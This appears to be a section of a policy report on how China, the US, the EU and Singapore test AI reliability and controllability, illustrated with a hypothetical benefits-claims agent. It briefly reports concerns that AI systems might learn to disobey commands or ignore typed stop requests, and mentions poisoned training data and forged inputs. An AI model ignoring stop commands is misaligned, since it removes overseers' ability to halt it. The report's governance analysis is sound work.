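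The team may also be unable to vouch for the underlying model. In its research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026) points out that organisations building on someone else's model often don't know its data or parameters and can only add safeguards around it. The academy, a state research institute known as CAICT, considers these safeguards insufficient against risks inside the model. The committee could therefore ask the supplier for its test records and make approval conditional on being told when the model changes.

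**Control by users.** The Measures do not define "control", "guide" or "intervene". A workable reading for the benefits agent is that staff can pause it, change its instructions while it runs, and take over or correct a single claim. The team could submit results from trials of stopping the agent and of lowering its payment limit halfway through a run, along with a record of how long handovers took. It should also submit the list of staff permissions to show who may use each control.

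The committee has to decide whether "users" means only the caseworkers who use the agent or also the claimants who use the service. If claimants count, the team should also show that they can reach a human caseworker and correct a wrong entry. The committee also has no definition of "basic operation" to rely on if a developer argues that the phrase covers pausing the agent but not changing how it treats irregular income.

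Plans are the easiest part to satisfy on paper, because two documents are enough. A useful monitoring plan would name an indicator, a limit, and the person who acts when the agent reaches that limit. For example, experts might check 300 random decisions a month and suspend automatic payments if they find eight or more errors. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate would reach that limit by chance in about one month in a hundred. If its error rate rose to 4 per cent, it would reach the limit in about nine months out of ten.

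Similarly, the committee can judge an emergency plan by its last drill. The drill record should show who paused the agent, what happened to the open claims and when caseworkers took them over. The committee may request all of this, but it would also comply with Article 15(3) if it accepted two untested documents.

Geopolitechs describes the Measures as creating an "operationalized indicator system", which seems too generous. The Measures tell committees which subjects to examine, which is more than the 2021 Norms did, but they don't specify what to count, as an indicator would.

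### Where measurements could come from

Article 4 of the Measures calls for a system of AI ethics standards, and China has several documents that might serve as these standards. One national standard contains finished tests, but it includes little of what Article 15(3) covers.

China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published the *Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0*, a set of principles, on 19 May 2026. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) lists Tsinghua University, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek among the drafters. The guidelines call for mechanisms for control, emergency response and intervention at key stages, and for keeping "human judgment, supervision, intervention and correction" in key processes. SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* notes that the guidelines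 create no new rules.

The committee's official summary, in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005 Ethics-Safety Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026), lists nine principles, including controllability, which it explains as "Control Remains with Humans". It divides duties between developers, service providers and users. Providers should guarantee a right to opt out and set up ways to intervene in an emergency, so an ethics committee could use the Guidelines to ask about the right of refusal that Article 15(3) leaves out. The summary's advice that developers not focus solely on metrics is sensible if they already have metrics, but the summary describes no tests.

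In September 2025, TC260 also issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which classifies risks and recommends countermeasures. It proposes grading risk by the setting, the system's level of intelligence and the scale of use. This grading could help a committee decide how closely to examine the benefits agent. The framework provides no procedure for measuring how quickly the agent stops or how often it is wrong.

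In May 2026, China's market regulator and its economic planning commission issued guidelines on AI metrology (metrology is the science of measurement), which set out a plan for building measuring tools. Xinhua's *两部门布局人工智能计量能力建设* (2026) reports that the goal is to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable". The agencies want research on monitoring the internal state of AI systems, national measurement standards for reliability and safety, and reference datasets for testing. They plan to begin with areas such as medicine and government supervision.

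Metrology could help ethics committees compare test results from different laboratories. If two laboratories test the same benefits agent with different claims and answer keys, one may report 99 per cent accuracy and the other 94, and nobody can tell which laboratory is stricter. Both could calibrate their tests against a shared reference set of claims, with answers that experts have checked. The committee would still have to decide whether 94 per cent was acceptable. Some of the claims would have to stay secret, because developers might train on any that were published.

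The finished tests are in the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分:评测指标与方法* (2025), a voluntary national standard (GB/T 45288.2-2025). It covers large models' abilities, such as extracting information, answering questions, holding a conversation and generating code. Testers need at least 200 items for each ability, run the set three times and average the results. Depending on the task, they calculate measures such as accuracy or have people rate the answers from 1 to 5 on eight scales.

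Two of these scales are relevant here. "Consistency" measures whether a model gives consistent answers when testers repeat a question, and "compliance" measures whether its output meets the user's requirements. A consistency score of 5 requires the model's reasoning to stay stable across different times and wordings, while a score of 4 allows occasional slight contradictions. However, following a request about the form of an answer is only weak evidence that an agent would obey a command to stop. The standard does not test stopping, handing over to a person, or recovering after a tool fails.

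The benefits agency could run the information extraction test three times on 200 payslips, which would produce 600 answers. If 98 per cent were right, the 12 errors could come from misreading the same four payslips in every run or 12 different payslips once each. These patterns need different remedies but give the same average, so an ethics committee should ask for the results of each run as well as the average.

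The three runs also use the same 200 payslips, so they do not count as 600 independent tests. If the agent misread the same four payslips in every run, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its error rate on similar payslips would be about 0.5 to 5 per cent. Even if it read all 200 correctly, the upper limit on that error rate would still be about 1.5 per cent.

The standard warns that accuracy is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If 95 per cent of applicants are eligible, an agent that approves everyone is 95 per cent accurate but finds none of the ineligible ones. Recall, the share of relevant cases that a system finds, would reveal this because it would be zero for ineligible applicants.

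Testers are supposed to examine advanced abilities, such as mathematical reasoning, only after a model has passed the basic tests, but the standard does not set a passing score. Its scale for harmful content also groups violence and discrimination with content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so a committee that saw only a low average could not tell whether the model had insulted disabled claimants or departed from the official political line.

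Industry associations have written narrower voluntary standards. The Chinese Institute of Command and Control published *复杂智能系统可靠性技术要求* (2025), on the reliability of complex intelligent systems. The China Federation of Electronics and Information Industry published *内容安全检测人工智能系统鲁棒性测评规范 第1部分：图像* (2023), on the robustness of systems that screen images for prohibited content. An ethics committee could borrow from these standards, but it would have to adapt an image-screening test heavily to use it on a system that handles benefit claims.

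### Early practice

The ministry is testing the Measures in selected cities before standards for the reviews are complete. In May 2026 it announced a pilot plan for provinces that host national zones for AI applications. According to Xinhua's *人工智能科技伦理审查与服务先导计划启动* (2026), these provinces are to write detailed provincial rules, help organisations set up committees, test service centres and conduct reviews, then develop technical standards based on those reviews. The ministry also plans a national network to monitor ethical risks and supply training materials.

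In August, the ministry said it was organising reviews in several cities and that China had developed nearly 200 key AI standards, as Beijing News reported in *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (2026). Neither news report gives the number of projects that committees approved or rejected, or an example of the evidence they accepted under Article 15(3). The number of standards is a poor measure of how well committees can measure control, because a standard for data formats counts as much as one for stopping an agent.

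Chinese experts openly acknowledge the lack of measurements. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that methods for identifying and testing AI risks were seriously inadequate, and that indicators such as hallucination and bias were hard to standardise. Results depend heavily on the setting and are difficult to reproduce. CAICT also found no agreement on test methods, datasets or metrics, which makes results from different organisations hard to compare. In its own tests, language models hallucinated in more than 10 per cent of outputs, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 per cent. Newer models may do better, but the Measures contain no standard for a committee to judge whether such a rate is too high.

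The economist Jiang Xiaojuan made a similar criticism in November, at the founding conference of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics. Jiang said that ethical demands are hard to apply because they come with principles but no concrete standards of measurement, according to Science and Technology Daily's *凝聚跨学科力量 服务国家科技伦理治理* (2026). The new society intends to study ethical norms and promote standards.

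Committees also differ in expertise. In Zhang's *AI与伦理* (2026), the medical ethicist Liu Junrong says that the quality of review varies between institutions and that members need professional knowledge as well as ethical awareness. Liu recommends hiring independent advisers when a committee lacks the right specialist, and warns researchers against complying in form only. These remarks concern medicine, where ethics committees have existed for much longer than in AI. AI committees may find review harder because they have to notice problems such as a test set of 300 claims that is really 30 claims in ten versions each.

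Uneven standards matter more when one committee relies on another's decision. The Measures allow organisations that run a project together to recognise each other's reviews. If one partner's committee accepted a 2 per cent error rate and the other's would have insisted on 0.5 per cent, the project could go ahead with the 2 per cent rate. Liu supports mutual recognition as a way to save time but says it does not mean skipping review.

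Foreign observers emphasise different aspects of the system. CSET describes the purpose of the 2025 draft as confirming that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. If so, a committee might examine a chatbot's influence on public opinion more closely than whether an AI agent that handles benefits can be stopped. Geopolitechs sees an engineering approach that puts more weight on controllability and risk prevention than Western frameworks do. The two views are compatible, because the list for expert review includes both influence on opinion and autonomous decisions in dangerous settings.

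SESEC expects the Measures to operate on the basis of standards and predicts that many more standards will appear. For now, the first committees choose their own limits, and standard-writers learn from them later. That could work if committees record the failure rates and stopping times they accept, and why. The pilot plan calls for a better system for sharing information about reviews. If this includes the test results behind each decision, the next committee that reviews a benefits agent would at least have a figure to compare it with.

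## How do the United States, the European Union and Singapore test for the same properties?

The United States, the European Union and Singapore, like China, mostly let the organisation that builds or uses an AI system set the pass mark. They differ in who runs the tests and what happens after a bad result. The US defence department tests its own systems under internal guidance. The EU makes suppliers test their systems and declare the results, and authorities can fine those that don't comply. Singapore publishes test software that companies may use if they wish.

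### The reasoning behind "reliable" and "governable"

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, proposed the two American terms in its 2019 *AI Principles* and explained what each was supposed to achieve.

The Board used "reliable" to mean that a system acts appropriately, safely and robustly within a defined domain of use. The department kept most of the Board's wording but replaced "robustness" with "effectiveness" in the list of things to test, which puts less weight on unusual conditions.

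The Board doubted that the department's established test methods would be enough for machine learning. If a system continues to learn in service, the results of tests done before deployment soon go out of date, so it also has to be tested while it runs. A model that stays fixed after training is easier to test but still needs new techniques. Some predictions also have no known right answer to compare them with. When several AI systems work together, the number of possible situations is so large that the Board thought testing them adequately "may in fact be impossible".

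The Board recommended that the department's research and engineering office look into benchmarks for AI performance, including comparisons with people, but proposed no numerical values. Human performance would give testers a baseline, but a system that beats it might still not be acceptable. If caseworkers decide 3 per cent of benefits claims wrongly, an AI agent with a 2 per cent error rate does better but still gets 200 in every 10,000 claims wrong.

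The amount of assurance a system needs would depend on its purpose. The Board thought perhaps none was necessary where nobody's life, well-being or property is at risk. The benefits agent wouldn't qualify for that exemption, because its mistakes can leave people without money for rent.

The "governable" principle is based on the expectation that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. The Board wanted designers to list possible failures, isolate parts of a system from one another and make systems safe to interrupt. It also wanted AI in high-risk, less mature applications to detect when it has left its domain of use, and then ask a human operator for guidance or halt. For example, a benefits agent tested only on employees' claims would have to recognise that an applicant is self-employed and pass the claim to a human operator.

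The Board explains in a footnote why it did not require that people be able to disable every AI system completely. The department might already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or recall after a certain point, and a stricter rule for AI could have constrained it. The Board also thought it reasonable to worry that AI systems might learn to disobey commands. As a compromise, it called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and the disengagement could be automatic.

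"Governable" therefore requires a stop command to work only before the point of no return. A tester has to find that point and check that the command works until then. For the benefits agent, that point is probably when the bank carries out the payment.

### The department's test guidance

In May 2024, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published four frameworks for testing and evaluating AI. The first two columns of the table follow the announcement by CDAO (2024). The third applies each framework to a claims agent in a Pentagon benefits office.

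| Framework | What it covers | What testers might do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Data integrity, bias, resilience, drift (a gradual change in data or performance) | Compare error rates on this month's payslips and last year's |
| Human-systems integration | Users' trust, mental workload, transparency | Plant wrong drafts and count how many caseworkers notice |
| Systems integration | Functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility, security | Make the tax register time out during a claim |
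| Operational | Effectiveness, suitability and survivability in realistic use | Run the agent beside caseworkers for a month |

The announcement names reliability but not disengagement or deactivation, the abilities that distinguish "governable" from the other principles. Testers could include stop commands when they test resilience or how people and the system work together, but a team that went through the announced subjects one by one could easily leave these commands out.

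CDAO called the frameworks a first step and promised guidebooks with more technical depth. A separate office, responsible for developmental testing, then issued the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The guidebook explains why government test teams can no longer test many AI components exhaustively. The components' outputs are unpredictable, small changes in input can change the result, and the models have too many parameters to examine one by one. Configurations also change often, which makes it hard to generalise test results from one version to the next.

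The guidebook recommends that testers join a project while developers are still choosing the data and training the model. It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that a component can't violate a stated property. Such a proof could show that the program around the benefits agent never sends two payment orders with the same number, but not that the agent understands a payslip, because nobody can define that understanding precisely enough for a proof.

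One design in the guidebook is a runtime assurance architecture, in which a simpler program monitors a complex component during operation and switches to a safe fallback when the component is about to break a limit. Such a monitor can count as a controller in ISO/IEC's terms.

For classifiers, the guidebook illustrates performance with a confusion matrix, a table that counts right and wrong answers separately for each category. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants are eligible. The benefits agent wrongly refuses ten of them and wrongly approves 15 of the 100 who are ineligible. Its accuracy is 97.5 per cent, but it has refused 1.1 per cent of eligible applicants and approved 15 per cent of ineligible ones. The agent would meet a requirement for 97 per cent accuracy but fail a requirement to approve no more than 5 per cent of ineligible applicants.

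Under the guidebook, test teams work with the people who write a system's requirements to make sure those requirements can be tested in practice. A requirement that no more than one medical file be misdirected per billion claims, for example, would be clear but useless, because testers could not feasibly run enough claims to check it. Each system's pass mark would therefore come from its own requirements, and two offices could set different pass marks for similar agents.

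The guidebook's first edition leaves the specific problems of testing generative AI, and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to later editions. It is therefore less suited to agents built on large language models, which involve both. According to the guidebook, ordinary software tests are enough for programs that follow only rules written by people.

### The principles and the weapons directive in 2026

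GAO's auditors still treated the 2020 principles as current policy in October 2026, but the White House had added a second set of terms in a memorandum dated 5 June. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires all AI that defence and intelligence agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each one.

The memorandum defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This is close to the engineering definition, which also specifies a period of time. The memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including conditions the system wasn't intended for. This goes further than the 2020 principle of reliability, which covers only defined uses. But the level isn't specified, so an agent whose accuracy fell from 98 to 60 per cent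 on photographed payslips and stayed there would arguably meet the definition.

Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. Controllability therefore covers more than an off switch, since it includes monitoring outcomes such as the average award to disabled claimants. Its definition doesn't mention stopping the system or entering a safe state, and it gives no time limit.

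The memorandum is more specific about who must not have control. Agencies are to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system on which military personnel depend, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This would solve one of the benefits agency's problems, which is that its supplier can replace the model without warning. It would also rule out a switch that lets the supplier act alone to stop a dangerous model, so the agency would have to detect the danger and act.

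The White House also ordered the Secretary of War, the intelligence director and the National Security Agency to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate", so some may remain classified. Outsiders may then know that an agency must test for controllability but be unable to find out how it does so.

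A second deadline, 3 September, applied to an update of Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) is the version of the directive that replaced the 2012 original. It requires that these weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that any AI in them be consistent with the 2020 principles. Realistic tests must show that a weapon works as expected against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or stop or request further instructions.

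This directive requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before deployment, unless the weapon is exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*. The review can keep a weapon out of service, but the policy does not ban any category of weapon. Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible policy office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "lays out requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

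The planned revision reopened a dispute about what the directive covers. There is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The American definition is functional and covers systems that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that the definitions should be updated rather than replaced.

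*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes extending the definition explicitly to software that assigns targets to drones. Officials tend to apply the directive to the drone, although the software may make the decision to strike. Extending the definition would change what testers examine. If the software assigned the wrong vehicle and the drone hit it in 99 of 100 trials, a test of the drone alone would record 99 successes.

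The memorandum also requires an annual review of the directive. This lets the department respond to new abilities, but makes it harder for a supplier starting a five-year weapon project to know which requirements will apply when the weapon is ready. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court.

### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

In February 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic entered a contract dispute over whether AI was reliable enough for a weapon. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for intelligence analysis, planning and other work, but its contracts had never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. According to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), the department insisted that suppliers accept "any lawful use" and remove their safeguards against both uses.

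Anthropic objected to surveillance on grounds of democratic values and to the weapons largely on grounds of reliability. Amodei, the company's chief executive, accepted that such weapons might one day be vital for national defence but considered today's frontier models "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He also doubted that they could replace the judgement of trained soldiers without proper oversight. The company offered to work with the department on research to improve reliability, but Amodei said the department had not accepted.

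The department threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk or to compel it under the Defense Production Act. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* reported that the department had already asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to document their reliance on Claude, and that the designation would bar defence contractors from using Anthropic's software. The department made the designation in March, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

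Amodei's statement gives no failure rate, test or sufficient level of reliability, so neither the department nor Anthropic could have shown whether a weapon met the company's condition. The statement concerns models, whereas the directive concerns whole weapons. A weapon containing an unreliable model could still behave acceptably if its other parts restricted it to a small area and a single type of target, although its designers would have to demonstrate that.

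The department reasonably argued that military decisions belong to the government, and Amodei accepted this. The department also had its own review procedure for autonomous weapons. But "any lawful use" is a legal limit and doesn't define an operating envelope. The 2020 principle commits the department to "explicit, well-defined uses", and a supplier that has agreed to any lawful use can't test its model for a use it doesn't know about. The department would have to define each use and test the model for it, while knowing less than the developer about how the model fails.

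In June, NSPM-11 strengthened the government's position by directing agencies to terminate contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies, with waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also tells agencies to prioritize research on reliability and controllability, which is close to what Anthropic had offered to do.

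### Civilian agencies and NIST

Civilian benefits agencies in the United States follow different rules from the Pentagon. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, treats AI that affects access to government benefits as "high-impact". Before using such a system, a federal agency must test it in conditions close to real ones. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The memorandum lets each agency decide which test result is good enough.

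A person harmed by a benefits system may also find a remedy in court. In its discussion of fairness, the Defense Innovation Board cites a 2016 ruling against Idaho, which used an automated tool to allocate disability benefits. The tool had flawed data and statistical errors, and the state had not disclosed its formula to recipients. The judge held that the program arbitrarily deprived people of property, violating due process. The Board wasn't sure the tool was AI, but the ruling didn't depend on that or on any standard for AI reliability.

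The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal measurement agency, supplies definitions and methods. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and treats it as a basis for the others. Validation means confirming with objective evidence that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. For reliability, NIST uses the engineering definition from an ISO/IEC document, which covers performance over a given period of time.

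A system can be reliable without being valid. If the benefits agency's written requirements contained last year's payment rates, an agent that always applied them would perform as required but wouldn't be fit for paying this year's benefits. NIST asks organisations to measure both properties and document the results, and lets them decide how much risk to tolerate.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) proposes a way for organisations to design such tests. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation follows four stages to turn its objectives into a customised assessment. The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

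For the benefits agent, an event could be a replay of 300 closed claims during which the tax register fails. A tool could be the program that compares the agent's log with the payment system, and the resulting data could inform a block on recovery from faults. The agency could add an event for stop commands if controllability were among its objectives, but if it weren't, the agency could complete the assessment without trying to stop the agent.

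NIST designed its draft AI evaluation framework to fit everything from statistical models to agents, and asked for comments until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. NIST is also preparing a first draft of a planned standard on the same subject, which likewise starts from requirements that each organisation defines. This flexibility lets both a hospital and a tax office use the methods, but two agencies that follow them correctly may produce results that can't be compared.

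### Human oversight and accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes control and reliability legal requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so the benefits agent would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which excludes the European counterpart of a disputed American weapon.

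Article 14 requires providers, the companies or agencies that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on what is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
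- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The last ability is closer to a testable requirement than the American definition of controllability, because it specifies the state that the system must reach. The benefits agent would fail if pressing the button left a payment half-recorded. But the article doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or how often the button must work. If an agent stopped safely in 97 of 100 trials, its provider would have to argue that this was enough, and an inspector who disagreed would have no required rate to cite.

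The duty on automation bias is even harder to test. A warning on the screen might make caseworkers aware of the bias without helping them catch more errors. Measuring what share of planted errors they catch would provide stronger evidence, but the article doesn't explicitly require providers to do so.

Article 14 sets one numerical requirement, which applies to certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Inspectors can easily check a log for the two confirmations. But the article sets no minimum for the share of false matches that the two people must catch, and they may well make the same mistake if both see the same misleading image.

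The next article covers accuracy and robustness (European Commission, *Article 15*). High-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of both and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and providers may use backups or fail-safe plans to achieve this. They must also resist outsiders' attempts to manipulate them. The article's examples of attacks include poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, which would include a forged payslip made to deceive the benefits agent.

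The article also requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses people with irregular incomes, and the provider uses its past decisions as training data. The next version learns that such people are ineligible and refuses more of them. Its accuracy might even rise if it is measured against the old decisions.

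Providers must state the system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use, so an agency buying the system can check the figure. If a provider declares 98 per cent accuracy on housing claims and the agency finds 92 per cent on its own sample, the agency has grounds for a complaint. Even if the provider had correctly declared 92 per cent, that level might not be appropriate. A careful agency would also ask for the results by type of claim before signing the contract.

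The Act comes closest to setting a threshold in Article 9, on risk management, which requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and suit the system's purpose. A provider can't choose a pass mark after seeing the results, but it can set a low one beforehand if it can defend the choice.

### European dates and standards

These duties were due to apply to benefit systems and most other listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. In spring 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Under the original Act, high-risk systems that public authorities use before the rules begin have until August 2030 to comply.

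If a provider follows a *harmonised* standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement, but only once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 for delivering these standards. One planned standard, prEN 18229, covers logging, transparency and human oversight in its first part and accuracy and robustness in its second.

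Neither Article 14 nor Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum accuracy, a maximum failure rate or a time limit for stopping a system. Such numbers are also hard to set in a general standard, which has to cover exam grading and border checks as well as benefits decisions. It is easier for a standard to specify how providers should choose a metric, build a test set and report uncertainty. Article 15 also requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology and benchmarking authorities. This could eventually produce shared tests, but the article sets no deadline for them.

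For most of the listed uses, including public benefits, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it complies. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in regulated products is assessed under the procedure for that product. National market surveillance authorities can later demand documents, test a system and order its withdrawal. A company that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

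Each member state decides how far such fines apply to its public bodies, so a benefits agency that built its own agent might face none. As the user, it would still have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the agent endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

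### Singapore's AI Verify

Singapore chose a voluntary approach. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched AI Verify in 2022 and released the software as open source a year later. AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests and covers 11 principles, including robustness, reproducibility, safety, accountability, and human agency and oversight.

In a process check, the organisation says whether it has taken a certain step and cites documents as evidence. For human oversight, the benefits agency might provide its list of staff permissions and its procedure for taking over a claim. In a technical test, the software runs the model on data and calculates a result. For example, it might add noise or blur to images and measure how much the model's accuracy falls.

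The original toolkit has technical tests for only three of the principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. It checks human agency and oversight only through documents. A company could therefore get a measured result for part of reliability but none for controllability. An agency that wanted to know whether its pause button worked would have to run its own test and attach the record as evidence.

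The original tests also suit conventional models that classify cases or predict numbers from tables and images. They could be used on a model that scores benefit applications, but not on an agent that reads letters and uses registers. IMDA and its partners have since released Project Moonshot, which runs benchmarks and adversarial prompts on language models. In a pilot that began in 2025, they paired organisations using generative AI with specialist testing firms, so that the firms could test whole applications in their real setting.

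AI Verify produces a report for the organisation to use internally or show to customers. It deliberately sets no ethical standards and doesn't guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. If accuracy fell from 95 to 70 per cent on blurred payslips, the report would show the drop, and readers would have to judge whether it was acceptable. This avoids the false reassurance of a seal of approval, but it also allows a company with poor results to advertise truthfully that it has tested its system with AI Verify.

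In January 2026 IMDA added a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which applies more directly to the benefits agent. Under it, organisations should assess and limit risks beforehand, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information and training they need. Limiting risks includes restricting an agent's tools, data and autonomy. For example, the benefits agent could be allowed to read the tax register but not change it, and to pay only up to a fixed amount.

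The framework recommends human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action, and regular checks that this oversight still works. It advises organisations to test whether an agent completes its task, follows policies and calls its tools correctly, and to repeat the tests because an agent may act differently each time. It also recommends a gradual launch and continued monitoring. These are sensible things to test for both control and reliability. As in the rest of Singapore's approach, the organisation decides how many runs are enough and how many failures it will accept.

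### Who tests, against what, and with what consequence

| | US defence | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Government test teams | Usually the provider, with later checks by authorities | The organisation itself or a firm it hires |
| Against what | Requirements for the particular system | The provider's metrics and thresholds, which must be "appropriate" | A checklist and software tests without a pass mark |
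| Consequence of a bad result | Officials can change, delay or refuse the system, or accept the risk | Correction, withdrawal from the market, fines | None under the framework itself |

In the American defence system, the customer tests the weapons, so the testers work for an organisation that will suffer if a weapon fails but may also want it quickly. Much of their evidence may stay secret. A European provider has an interest in a good result, but it must document its metrics and declare the system's accuracy to customers, and an authority can check the claim. Testing is voluntary in Singapore, so an organisation that expects a bad result can choose not to test.

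Suppose the benefits agent decides 2 per cent of all claims wrongly, but 8 per cent of claims from self-employed people. In a Pentagon benefits office, whether the agent passed would depend on the requirement the office had written, and it might pass if that requirement covered only the overall error rate. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, the provider could declare 98 per cent accuracy, and an inspector could object that an 8 per cent error rate was not appropriate for people who depend on the money. A court might have to decide what "appropriate" means. In Singapore, the agency could measure the difference, record it in a report and keep using the agent.

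A faulty pause button would be easiest to challenge in the EU, because Article 14 of the AI Act expressly mentions a procedure that halts the system in a safe state. American officials could order a repair under the governable principle or the 2026 definition of controllability, but outsiders could not use either text to compel one. In Singapore, the agency's documents might describe a pause procedure that nobody had tested.

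## Why do the principles rarely come with measurable thresholds?

An agency can turn a principle of human control into a pass-or-fail test in an afternoon. Article 3(IV) of China's 2021 Norms gives people "the right to terminate AI system operations at any time" (CSET's translation). To test the benefits agent against that right, the agency has to make six choices that the Norms leave open.

| Question | The agency's choice | Reason |
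|---|---|---|
| Who may stop the agent? | Any supervisor on duty | A claimant could halt everyone else's payments |
| Through which control point? | A button that blocks all the agent's outgoing actions | Models sometimes ignore typed requests |
| How fast? | Five seconds from the command to the last letter, register entry or payment | At 600 payments an hour, about one more gets out |
| Into which safe state? | No new decisions, every open claim on hold, payments already approved by caseworkers still go out | A full stop on payment day would leave people without money |
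| In what share of attempts? | 99.9% | With 20 stops a year, one failure in 50 years |
| With what confidence? | 95% | A common convention in statistics |

By the rule of three, the last two rows mean that the agency needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. At two minutes each, the trials take 100 hours on one copy of the service or ten hours on ten copies. Even a good agent, whose button failed only once in 10,000 attempts, would have a 26 per cent chance of failing the test through at least one failure in 3,000 trials.

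The phrase "at any time" increases the number of trials needed. If one trial in 30 simulates payment day, only about 100 trials cover it. If none of those fail, the agency can conclude only that the failure rate on payment day is below about 3 per cent. To claim 99.9 per cent for payment day as well, it would need another 3,000 trials under those conditions.

The stop test also doesn't show whether a supervisor would know when to press the button, and it leaves out much of Article 3(IV), including the claimant's right to refuse the service. To check that right, the agency could have 60 test applicants ask for a human caseworker. If all 60 reached one within five working days, the agency could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 5 per cent of such requests would miss that deadline. But if caseworkers then took eleven weeks over a claim that the agent decides in two days,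 few claimants who needed the money for rent would use the right. The Norms don't specify how much slower the human route may be.

Still, the agency needed no new science to write the test. The lack of thresholds must have other causes.

### Wording that everyone can sign

Vague wording makes agreement easier. Drafters can all support human control while disagreeing about who should have it, and setting a number would expose the disagreement. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) counted at least 84 public and private initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many of them rely on concepts such as fairness and dignity, which people with different political views can reasonably interpret in conflicting ways. Mittelstadt warns against mistaking a compromise on such words for agreement about what developers should do.

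*Bridging the Gap* (2021) argues for "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people settle on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. Such agreements can help when action is urgent and deeper agreement is far off, but a sloppy one may only add to the many broad principles that have little effect on policy. Signatories to ethics norms tend to do the opposite of what the paper recommends, agreeing on a broad reason but leaving the policy open.

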